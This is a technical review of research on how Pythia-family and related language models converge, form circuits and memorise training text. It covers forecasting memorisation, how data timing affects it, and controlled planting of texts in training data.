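Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because a small change in probability may or may not switch an answer. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size. Up to about step 16, the models gave every token a similar probability. By step 256 they were much more alike, because they all predicted tokens by overall frequency and largely ignored context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they learned to use context and became less alike, although all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as at the start.

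Larger models agree more across runs, which is encouraging for anyone who has only one run of a 12B model, but a trend seen up to 410M may not hold at a size so much larger. The five runs also include seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410M, which may make the 410M models look less alike than they would without failed runs.

During training, the models came to agree on common words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. The text people want removed from a model often consists of names, addresses and other rare strings, so the results of unlearning experiments probably vary more by chance than an average over ordinary text would suggest.

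Changing the seed changes both a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, but PolyPythias includes extra runs at 160M parameters that vary each separately. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used these runs in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to study which training texts move a model towards its final parameters. Literary texts did so more strongly early in training, and scientific and technical texts did so later. This pattern hardly changed when only the starting parameters differed, and varied somewhat more when the data order differed. It was broadly the same from 70M to 12B, but several of the changes during training came later in smaller models. Two sizes compared at the same step can therefore be at different stages of learning.

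### Stable mechanisms in shifting components

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for similar regularities inside the models. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. A circuit is a small set of heads and other components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a particular task. To find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, they looked for the fewest connections that kept at least 80% of a model's performance when the rest of the model received signals from a misleading input.

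One task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the fully trained 160M model, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. Once formed, this procedure lasted for the rest of training, and the models up to 2.8B used much the same procedure.

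The attention heads that performed the task changed during training. In the 160M model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model still did the task. Another head in the same model continued sequences such as days of the week, then lost that function late in training, just as a different head took it up.

The name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000) at every size that learned the task. This timing fits the early learning phase in PolyPythias. Larger models did not always learn faster; the 6.9B and 12B models learned the name task at about the same pace as the 160M model. Circuits in larger models tended to have more components.

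Tigges and colleagues used one run per size, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares runs with different random seeds. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar times in different Pythia runs, but often in different layers. An unlearning method that edits particular heads would therefore have to locate them again in each model, even when the models are the same size. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, so it is unknown whether the overall procedure is also stable on harder tasks, which they point out may allow a greater variety of solutions.

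### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw on much of this work in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* to argue that most research focuses on correcting finished models, and that researchers should also ask why training produced the behaviour. One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

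They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget, but they can predict few other properties. The pronoun study shows that changing the data late in a run can change the result, but developers cannot use it to work out how many pronouns to change to reach a chosen level of bias.

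The paper also points out that averaging over seeds is a choice about what to explain, because it treats anything peculiar to one run as noise. That makes sense when studying training in general, but someone who asks which texts shaped a particular released model needs those peculiarities. Unlearning research involves both kinds of question, since a method should work on any run, while a request to delete data concerns one specific model.

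Biderman, Khan and colleagues answer four objections to seeking a theory. One is that engineering works well enough without theory, and they reply that success at one scale gives limited guidance about the next. Another is that neural networks are too complex or too random for theory, and they reply that physics and genetics also describe random processes statistically. PolyPythias partly supports this second reply, because the timing of learning and the average scores are regular even though individual answers are not.

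Another objection is that AI systems can do the research themselves, whether or not people understand the results. The paper's answer is that this would produce better models faster without explaining how they fail. That is a fair answer to automated searches for higher scores, but it is weaker against AI systems that researchers direct to find and test explanations.

The last objection is that safety problems need fixes now. The paper accepts that short-term fixes are often necessary, but blames recurring failures, such as prompts that bypass safety training, on relying too heavily on such fixes. The objection may be stronger for data removal, because a deletion request can arrive years after training, and a better training procedure can't remove data from a model that already exists.

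## Predicting which texts a large model will memorise

If developers knew before a training run which texts the model would memorise, they could remove the sensitive ones and have less to unlearn afterwards. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tested whether they could use training runs that need less compute to predict, for each sequence, whether the finished 12B Pythia model would memorise it.

### The task and how to score it

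The researchers counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly (a memorisation score of 1). They tested only the first 64 tokens of each sequence because running text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it. By this test, the 12B model had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million of 146 million.

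*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tests both smaller, fully trained Pythia models and earlier checkpoints of the 12B model as predictors. If a predictor has memorised a sequence, the paper predicts that the finished 12B model will have memorised it too.

A hit is a sequence that both models memorised. A false alarm is one that only the predictor memorised, and a miss is one that only the finished 12B model memorised. Two standard measures follow:

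$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Precision is the share of sequences predicted to be memorised that actually are. Recall is the share of memorised sequences that were predicted.

Recall matters more than precision to a developer who wants to keep a model from memorising a text. If the developer fails to predict that the full model will memorise the text, they pay for the full training run and get a model that can recite, for example, someone's phone number. A false alarm only leads them to abandon a cheap trial run unnecessarily.

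### What the predictors found and missed

The table gives results for some of the predictors. The last two columns suppose that the 12B model has memorised 1,000 sequences.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 803 | 9 |
| 410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 599 | 26 |
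| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 446 | 44 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 342 | 66 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 205 | 104 |
| 12B after 23M sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 | 500 | 45 |
| 12B after 44M sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 | 425 | 53 |
| 12B after 85M sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 | 289 | 69 |
| 12B after 126M sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 84 | 55 |

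The 70M model has memorised only 197 of the 1,000 sequences that the 12B model has memorised, so it fails to predict the other 803. But of the roughly 206 sequences the 70M model has memorised, only 9 are ones the 12B model has not. If the 70M model can recite a text, the 12B model almost certainly can too.

If the 70M model cannot recite a text, the 12B model is only slightly less likely to memorise it. The 12B model memorised 1.62% of all sequences, and about 1.3% of those that the 70M model had not memorised. The share falls to about 0.3% for sequences that the 6.9B model had not memorised, but training that model takes more than half as much compute as training the 12B model.

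These results hold up under a stricter test and on different data. When Biderman and colleagues required twice as many matching tokens, recall fell to 0.140 for the 70M model and 0.775 for the 6.9B model. In the deduplicated suite, recall was 0.218 and 0.807 for the same two sizes.

### Comparing predictors at equal cost

A late checkpoint has high recall, but by then the developer has paid for most of the run. A fair comparison holds compute fixed, and Biderman and colleagues estimate compute with a common rule:

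$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The finished 6.9B model and the 12B checkpoint at 85 million sequences each take about 58% of the compute of the full 12B run. The 6.9B model identifies 795 of the 1,000 sequences, and the checkpoint identifies 711. The finished 2.8B model also identifies more than the 12B checkpoint at 44 million sequences, although it takes less compute to train.

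The comparison is slightly uneven because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences. All the checkpoints had trained on those, so the restriction probably does not put them at a disadvantage. Checkpoints also have a practical advantage that the compute figures do not include. A developer who finds nothing worrying can continue training the same model, whereas a smaller model is an extra expense unless it is useful in its own right.

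An earlier draft of the study reached the much more hopeful conclusion that developers could rely on early checkpoints to predict what the finished model would not memorise. It gave the checkpoint at 23 million sequences a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500, but the recall figures were wrong because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version gives a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.918, and concludes that neither much smaller models nor early checkpoints predict memorisation well for the compute they use.

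Biderman, Khan and colleagues repeat the old claim that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models do, but elsewhere in the same paper they call the method insufficient.

The corrected study also recommends model sizes for trial runs with limited compute. Below about 1% of the final run's compute, a larger model trained briefly predicts memorisation better than a smaller one trained for longer. Between 1% and 10%, size makes little difference. Above 10%, the best choice is the smallest model that can use all the available compute without training on more tokens than the final run will. The study also suggests moving sensitive texts to the start of training so that the trial run includes them. This assumes that a text's position has no effect on memorisation, which later studies dispute.

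### How much a model memorises and which texts

Results from studies of model size are much stronger evidence that the amount of memorisation rises regularly as models grow than that researchers can predict which texts a larger model will memorise. The studies often fail to distinguish these two claims.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences a smaller model memorised as a share of the number the 12B model memorised. That share is 21% for the 70M model, 43% for the 410M model, 60% for the 1.4B model and 90% for the 6.9B model. Each doubling of size adds roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. A straight line fitted to the five smallest models, plotted against the logarithm of their size, predicts the 12B model's total to within about 13%. But the largest of those five, the 1.4B model, identifies only 554 of the 1,000 sequences.

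Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorisation" for cases in which a large model memorises data that smaller models gave no sign of memorising. The high precision figures indicate that the 12B model memorises nearly everything a small model does, plus much more, rather than a quite different set of texts. The 70M model had memorised so little that its recall could not have exceeded about 0.21, even with no false alarms.

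The forecasts used the all-or-nothing test, which ignores partial matches, so a finer measure might do better. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) sorted sequences into five bands by memorisation score and followed them from the 410M model to the 2.8B model, then to the 12B model. More than 90% of the highly memorised sequences stayed that way. Most of the others also stayed in their band, so a partial match at one size usually does not become a full match at the next, though sequences with a partial match may still be at higher risk than those with none.

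Chen and colleagues also argue that memorisation approaches a ceiling, because the number of fully memorised sequences rose more between 70M and 2.8B parameters than between 2.8B and 12B. This is weak evidence, since the first interval is a fortyfold increase in size and the second only about fourfold. In the deduplicated models they studied, the increase per doubling of model size did not shrink.

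Some misses may also be due to chance, but a single 12B run is not enough to tell. If a second 12B run memorised only 900 of the same 1,000 sequences, a 6.9B model's recall of 0.795 would be quite good by comparison.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected texts

A forecast might improve if it took account of what the texts are like. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* divides the sequences that the deduplicated Pythia models memorised into three groups:

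- **Recited** texts occur at least six times in the training data. Many are software licences, religious texts or standard passages from web pages.
- **Reconstructed** texts follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as a numbered list of chapters, so a model can continue them without having stored them.
- **Recollected** texts are the rest. They are rare and follow neither pattern.

The threshold is six because, around that number of copies, perplexity differed most between the texts that the 12B model had memorised and those it had not. For texts with very many copies, perplexity hardly differed between the two groups.

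Recited texts were the majority at every size. The recollected share grew fastest, from 4.49% of what the 70M model memorised to 11.34% for the 12B model. Because the 12B model also memorised over four times as much in total, the number of recollected texts rose roughly elevenfold. Recollected texts matter most for privacy, since personal details may occur only once or twice in the training data. But they account for only about 13% of the extra memorisation, so most of the text that the 12B model memorised and the 70M model did not is repeated or patterned.

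The model may also have seen "rare" texts more often than their copy counts suggest. Because training included a second pass through the deduplicated data, the model may have seen a text twice even if the data contained only one copy. Many recollected texts are legal or religious passages that differ slightly from other versions, so the model may have trained on many near-copies.

To predict memorisation, the same study fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the candidates for each of the three groups. Together, the three regressions did better than a single regression for all texts, but precision was low for rare texts. Additional copies raised the chance of memorisation for texts with up to five copies and made little difference above that. Rare tokens made a rare text less likely to be memorised. One of the inputs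 was the model's own perplexity on the text, so this method can explain what a trained model has memorised but cannot forecast it before training.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three groups correspond to different processes inside the model. They recorded the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, while Pythia models of 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B processed the sequences. They then trained small image-recognition networks to identify each sequence's group from those weights. They scored the networks by F1, a single number that is high only if precision and recall are both high.

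With the three groups plus unmemorised text as classes, recollected texts had the lowest F1, at 64.7%. With a simpler division into guessed, recalled and unmemorised texts, the lowest F1 was 89.0%. "Guessed" texts are those whose continuation largely follows from the prompt, regardless of how many copies there are. Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the simpler division still scored much higher after a correction for this.

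Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism and that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Even if the model recalls rare and common texts in the same way, it may still have stored some rare ones. The experiment also left out the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, which may store part of the text.

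### Redundancy as a clue

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, studied redundancy, meaning how much of a text can be removed or garbled without losing its content. A repetitive text has high redundancy, and a dense string of unusual words has low redundancy. They tested about 10,000 sequences on Pythia models, and roughly 79% of the memorised ones had low redundancy. They counted a sequence as memorised if more than half of the adjacent token pairs matched, which is a looser test than exact matching.

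They also altered the prompts by inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens. When they changed 16 of the prompt's 32 tokens, the 12B model's score fell by 0.16 on low-redundancy texts and by 0.08 on high-redundancy ones. This fits the idea that a model needs the exact prompt when the other words provide little information.

In another of their comparisons, replacing 30 tokens lowered scores by 0.6 for memorised texts and only 0.01 for unmemorised ones. This difference shows less than it seems to, because unmemorised texts have low scores to begin with and little room to fall.

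The paper's abstract ends with the claim that more redundant content is more memorable and more fragile, but the figures show the opposite. The paper also reports average redundancy between 4.15 and 4.45, although its printed formula cannot give a value above 2. The study gives some reason to think that most memorised text is more than simple repetition, but it does not provide a measure developers could use for forecasting.

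### Attempts since the original study

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict, from a Pythia model's internal signals, which tokens of a continuation the model would get right. For 32-token continuations from the 12B model, the network's predictions were correct for about 80.8% of tokens, but they were correct for every token in only 6.4% of sequences. The model had hardly memorised most of those sequences, so the network did worst on memorised texts, which are the ones that matter here. Like the regressions, this method requires the trained model.

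In mid-2026, Biderman, Khan and colleagues still listed the original question as an open problem. That September, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reported a more promising approach based on early checkpoints. For each Pythia size they studied, they took 64 sequences that the finished model had memorised and 64 that it had not, choosing the second group to have similar numbers of copies to the first.

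At each checkpoint, they measured the loss on a sequence and simulated a training step that included it. They then calculated how much the sequence's own contribution to that step would help the model predict it, and how much the contributions of other texts would counteract that help. A linear classifier used these measurements to predict whether the finished model would memorise the sequence.

For the 1B model, accuracy was 90.6% at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, and reached 96.1% by step 40,000. Using loss alone, accuracy at step 10,000 was 84.4%. The extra measurements helped more for the 6.9B model, raising accuracy at that step from 77.3% to 88.3%. Larger models also predict unmemorised text well, so a low loss is weaker evidence of memorisation.

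These accuracy figures come from a sample in which half the sequences were memorised, but the 1B model memorised only about 0.9% of its training data. If the classifier made errors at the same rate across the whole dataset, fewer than one in ten of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. It might do better in practice, because unmemorised sequences ordinarily have fewer copies than those in this sample and should be easier to rule out. A developer with a short list of sensitive texts could also tolerate many false alarms.

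Eichin and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that computing the measurements for the entire dataset is infeasible. They did not test the 12B model. Their method forecasts the rest of a run already under way, so a developer could not use it to decide which texts to leave out before training starts.

They found a problem that also affects the original study. When they repeated the 32-token test on a sample of sequences from Biderman and colleagues' published list of memorised texts, between 10% and 20% failed. They think the likely cause is small numerical differences between computer systems. Some of the 205 sequences that the 6.9B model missed could be borderline cases of this kind, which no predictor could get right consistently.

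### Repetition or ease of prediction

All this work on Pythia is observational, like the study of frequent terms. A software licence is repeated thousands of times, but it also uses stock phrases that a model could predict fairly well from other legal text. When the 12B model reproduces the licence, these studies cannot show whether it does so because of the repetition or the predictable wording.

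Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that predictability matters even for rare texts. In the 1B model, the loss on recollected texts was already lower than on the comparison texts by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. A text with five copies spread at random through the data has about a 3% chance of having appeared by then. Most of these texts must therefore have been easier to predict before the model trained on any exact copy, perhaps because it had already trained on similar passages.

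*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed the exact text of a set of memorised sequences from the training data, then trained a 1B OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The new model still completed 74.4% of those sequences word for word, so deleting the exact text prevented about a quarter of the matches. Near-copies or overlapping fragments could have remained in the data, or the model could have worked out the continuations from general patterns.

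A reference model for unlearning can therefore pass an extraction test on text that was never in its training data, and a forecast based on extraction may partly predict which texts are easy to guess. To separate memorisation from guessing, researchers need text whose content and number of copies they control, such as random strings planted in the training data at known rates.

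## Estimating from the data order whether timing affects memorisation

If models memorise texts seen late in training more readily than those seen early, a developer could protect sensitive texts by moving them to the start. Biderman and colleagues tested for this effect in the original Pythia study. They expected to find it because a model has less time to incorporate later texts into its general representation of language. They found no such effect, but later studies with more sensitive methods did.

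### A null result from counting

They ran the 32-token extraction test on the 12B model, split the training sequences into consecutive slices of 512, and counted the memorised sequences in each slice.

Suppose every sequence has the same small chance of ending up memorised, whatever its position and whatever happens to its neighbours. The memorised sequences then form a Poisson process, meaning that they are scattered at random with a constant average rate. The chance that a slice contains k of them is

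$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where λ is the average number per slice. At the 12B model's overall rate of 1.62%, λ is about 8.3, and counts from 5 to 12 are ordinary.

Biderman and colleagues checked the fit with a Q-Q plot, which plots the sorted observed counts against the values expected from a Poisson distribution. A good fit produces a straight line, and they got one with both versions of the Pile. They concluded that developers cannot reduce memorisation by placing texts at the beginning or end of training.

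This check is weak because sorting the counts discards the order of the slices. Suppose the average rose steadily by 20% during training, from 7.5 to 9.0 per slice (invented figures). The standard deviation of the counts would be 2.90, compared with 2.87 if there were no trend, and the difference would be too small to see on the plot. Yet the second half of training would contain about 107,000 more memorised sequences than the first. Biderman and colleagues got similar plots with other slice sizes, which counts against a very large trend but not against a modest one.

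Repeated texts also make any effect of timing harder to detect. Most of what Pythia memorises occurs at least six times in the data. If a text has six copies scattered at random, an early copy has about a two in three chance of having another in the last fifth of training. The test would count the early copy as memorised even if the model memorised the text because of the late one.

### Counterfactual memorisation

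Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, approached the question through counterfactual memorisation, the difference that training on a text makes to how well the model predicts it. For a text x that the model trained on at step g, its value at a later checkpoint c is

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x;g) - Y_c(x;\infty)$$

Y is the text's log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, so a higher value means the model predicts the text better. The symbol ∞ means that the model never trained on the text.

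We can measure a model's performance on a text x that it trained on, but not how it would have performed without training on x, because that version of the model does not exist. Earlier researchers trained many models on different subsets of the data and compared those trained on x with those that were not. This comparison averages over training runs, so it describes a type of model rather than the particular one a developer has released. Extraction tests avoid the need for a comparison model by assuming that the model could not have produced x without training on it, but this assumption fails for predictable text.

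Lesci and colleagues instead estimated the average effect for a group of texts that the model trained on at about the same time. They compared this group with held-out texts, on which the model never trained. The simplest estimate subtracts the held-out average from the trained group's average at the same checkpoint. But if the held-out texts happen to be harder, the difference in difficulty will look like memorisation.

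### Difference-in-differences

Economists have a standard remedy called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. It takes the trained group's improvement since the last checkpoint before it was used, and subtracts the held-out group's improvement over the same period:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

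The bars mark group averages, and g−1 is that earlier checkpoint. In this invented example, the model trains on one group between steps 40,000 and 41,000.

| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group, average log-likelihood | −5,000 | −4,960 | −4,940 |
| Held-out group, average log-likelihood | −5,100 | −5,090 | −5,045 |
| Trained group's improvement since step 40,000 | | 40 | 60 |
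| Held-out group's improvement since step 40,000 | | 10 | 55 |
| Estimated memorisation | | 30 | 5 |

At step 41,000 the trained group is 130 points ahead of the held-out texts, but it was 100 points ahead before the model had trained on it, so only 30 points count as memorisation. By step 65,000 the trained group's score has risen further, but nearly all of that gain is general improvement that the held-out texts share, and only 5 points of memorisation remain.

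The estimate assumes parallel trends and no anticipation. "Parallel trends" means that if the model had not trained on the texts, its scores on them would have improved by the same amount on average as its scores on the held-out texts. "No anticipation" means that a text has no effect before the model trains on it. An earlier copy of the text breaks this second assumption because the score before training on it already includes some memorisation, so Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models. Copies of held-out texts in the training data would also make memorisation look smaller, by raising the comparison group's score.

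Comparing each group with its own earlier scores also reduces noise, because a difficult text is difficult at both checkpoints. If the scores at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate has a tenth of the variance of the simple comparison.

### Results by model size

Lesci and colleagues studied models of six sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B. They sampled 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 training steps and added 2,000 held-out sequences. They scored all the sequences at 96 checkpoints up to step 95,000, near the end of the first pass through the data.

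Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. In the 70M model, no effect of training on a text lasted beyond the next checkpoint. In the larger models, the average effect faded for about 25,000 steps (52 billion tokens) and then levelled off.

The effect of timing depended on when memorisation was measured. Right after the model trained on a text, memorisation was stronger if the text came early in the run, when the learning rate was high. By step 95,000, it was strongest for the most recent texts and could not be distinguished from zero for many earlier groups, though some may have remained, since each group had only 100 texts. Lesci and colleagues advise putting texts that a model should not memorise in early batches, which Biderman and colleagues had said would not work.

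They attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistics. Their results support this. When they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410M model disappeared. In the invented example above, 30 points spread over 2,048 tokens makes each token only about 1.5% more probable, which would rarely change which token the model predicts.

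The data order was random, so the difference between early and late texts is good evidence that timing has an effect. The evidence about size is harder to interpret because the 70M model's peak learning rate was about eight times the 12B model's. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates overwrite what a model stored earlier, so part of the smaller model's forgetting could come from its learning rate.

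### Separating recency from the learning rate

In Pythia the learning rate falls during training, so a text seen late is both more recent and followed by smaller updates. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, removed the effect of the falling rate by training a 100M model on 500 billion tokens at a constant rate, without repeating any data. At several checkpoints, they compared the loss on past training texts with the loss on unseen ones. The advantage of past texts, measured as lower loss, peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after the model had trained on them and mostly faded between 1 and 5 billion. This pattern was the same at every checkpoint from 20 to 500 billion tokens.

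Recent texts can therefore have an advantage without a falling learning rate. The advantage also fades quickly enough to fit the result for Pythia 70M. Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so an advantage this brief would nearly vanish within one or two checkpoints.

The learning rate still affects which texts a model retains best. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished models, from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on their own training batches in the order they were trained on. When they cut a 610-million-parameter model's learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the model did best on texts from before the cut. When the rate fell steadily to zero, it did best on texts from slightly before the end of training. The model saw the last texts most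 recently, but they hardly changed it because the learning rate was near zero.

For a given learning-rate schedule, the shape of the curve depended mainly on one quantity:

$$T = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

Here B is the number of tokens in a batch, η is the peak learning rate, D is the total number of training tokens, and λ now stands for weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This shrinking makes the effect of old updates gradually fade. T is roughly the fraction of the run over which they fade, and a larger T moves the best-retained point earlier.

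Models from 111M to 3.3B parameters had curves of similar shape and depth when they had the same T and the same number of training tokens per parameter. More tokens per parameter made the dip in loss shallower. The larger Pythia models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller ones, so their stronger memorisation may owe a good deal to that ratio and less to size itself.

### Traces of the order in finished models

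In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the effect of timing to show that one model derives from another. They took a random sample of training sequences and recorded the log-likelihood the model assigned to each. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, they subtracted the log-likelihood that an independent reference model assigned to the same sequence. They then calculated the rank correlation between the result and the training order. A model unrelated to that training run should show no correlation, because the order was random.

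The tests on the standard Pythia models used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed by chance. The last column gives the approximate correlation that each p-value implies for a sample of this size.

| Model | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 10⁻²³ | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.05 |
| 6.9B | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.08 |
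| 12B | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.09 |

The effect is real but tiny. It grows with model size, as in the study by Lesci and colleagues, but even in the 12B model, training order accounts for less than 1% of the variation between sequences in this adjusted score.

The trace also persists through further training. In the deduplicated 6.9B model, the order of texts from before step 70,000 was still detectable 70,000 steps later. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. Fine-tuning can leave a similar trace. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its average internal signals for each stage's texts lay along a line in training order.

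The test also showed that the suite's current model labelled as the deduplicated 2.8B was almost certainly trained on the wrong dataset. The model shows a strong correlation with the order of the standard data (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) and none with the deduplicated order. Lesci and colleagues had left it out because its checkpoints did not seem to match the data order. Studies that treat it as deduplicated may have counted copies in the wrong data.

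Biderman, Khan and colleagues, whose lead author also led the Pythia study, now accept that the later work confirmed the original prediction. They are right about the probability a model assigns to its training texts. The evidence is weaker for word-for-word recitation, which the Poisson study measured, because neither Lesci and colleagues nor Kuditipudi and colleagues counted extractable sequences. Biderman, Khan and colleagues do cite another group's finding that memorisation scores spike at the end of training, but they also cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through, so memorisation probably doesn't simply rise as training goes on.

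### Average trends and individual texts

Lesci and colleagues also found that the pattern of memorisation over training in the 12B model correlates well with the pattern in models as small as 410M. The correlation was weaker for the 70M and 160M models, possibly because their training was unstable. The strong correlation with the 410M model seems to conflict with the earlier forecasting results, in which the 410M model identified only 40% of the sequences that the 12B model memorised.

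The two results are compatible because averaging removes the differences between texts. Suppose training on texts A and B raises their scores by 60 and 0 points in a small model, and by 0 and 60 in a large one. The average is 30 in both, so the small model predicts the large model's average exactly but is wrong about each text. A correlation also ignores the overall level, so it could be high even if the large model memorised ten times as much. Every model trained on the same texts in the same order, so some of the agreement may be specific to that order.

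Eichin and colleagues simulated training steps and found one reason why texts differ. For memorised texts with more than five copies, updates from other data worked against the memorised continuation through most of training, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it. For rare memorised texts, updates from other data had little effect on average.

How a single exposure fades is therefore a poor guide to how memorisation changes for a text with many copies. Lesci and colleagues' use of difference-in-differences assigns each text one training step, so it does not fit a text whose fifty copies appear at fifty steps. Even the second pass through the deduplicated Pile is awkward to analyse, because the same documents can fall into different sequences. A developer cannot use the method to determine whether twenty copies close together near the end of training are memorised more strongly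 than twenty spread evenly. Answering that requires control over both the number of copies and their timing, as in *Hubble* (2025). Its models scored lower on memorisation tests when they were given planted texts only early in training than when they were given them late.

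## Planting text in the training data at known rates

Researchers can separate the effect of repetition from that of predictable wording by inserting a randomly chosen number of copies of each text into the training data. In *Hubble*, Johnny Wei, Ameya Godbole and colleagues trained a model suite for this purpose.

### Hubble's models and planted texts

The core of the suite is eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1B or 8B parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. The standard version is filtered web text, and the other adds planted texts to it. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. All the models have the same batch size and peak learning rate, which removes one of the differences between sizes in Pythia.

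The planted texts imitate material that causes legal or scientific trouble when models memorise it. The copyright texts are 1,000-character passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles. The privacy texts are court records, chat logs and invented biographies with details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. The third kind is questions from standard tests with their answers, and memorising these can make a model look more capable than it is.

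Wei and colleagues planted each text in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random (some small collections used only 0, 1, 16 and 256). For every text with 256 copies, about ten had one copy and 28 had none.

A training sequence is 2,048 tokens long and usually contains several documents with a marker between them. To plant a copy, the program picks a sequence and inserts the text between two of its documents, with a marker on each side. It then trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the planted text, so planted texts are always complete, whereas an ordinary document can be split between two sequences. No sequence receives more than one copy.

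The copy counts would be wrong if the web text already contained some of the planted texts. The researchers searched for long overlaps and removed 7,540 matching web documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Short test questions could match many harmless documents, so in those cases they dropped the question instead of the documents.

Counting every copy, the planted texts total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. A batch of 1,024 sequences contains about 17 planted copies in the smaller corpus and three to four in the larger. The planted text did not noticeably change the models' scores on general tests.

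### Why random assignment matters

Because chance decided the counts, the texts with 64 copies are on average as easy to predict as the texts with none. The average effect of k copies on a model is then simply

$$\hat{\tau}(k) = \bar{Y}_k - \bar{Y}_0$$

where the two terms are the model's average scores on texts with k copies and on texts with no copies. Lesci and colleagues had to assume that their trained and held-out texts would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Hubble doesn't need that assumption.

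Memorisation has to be measured by comparing planted and unseen biographies within one model. The models trained on planted biographies also gave higher probability than the standard models did to biographies they had never seen, because they had learned the template. A comparison with the standard models would count this general learning as memorisation.

Random assignment does not help if one planted text affects the score on another. This happened with ELLie, a small test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words. Many of its items share a first sentence, and the random draw put related items in different groups. The models trained on planted text correctly answered more than half of the items that had zero planted copies, while the standard models answered almost none correctly. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unusable for measuring the effect of copy counts.

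To check for interference between the three kinds of planted text, they also trained three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one kind. Each model's results on that kind matched those of the model trained on all three. This is good evidence that the kinds can be studied together, at least at 1B. It does not rule out interference within a kind, as the problem with ELLie shows.

### Copies, size and membership inference

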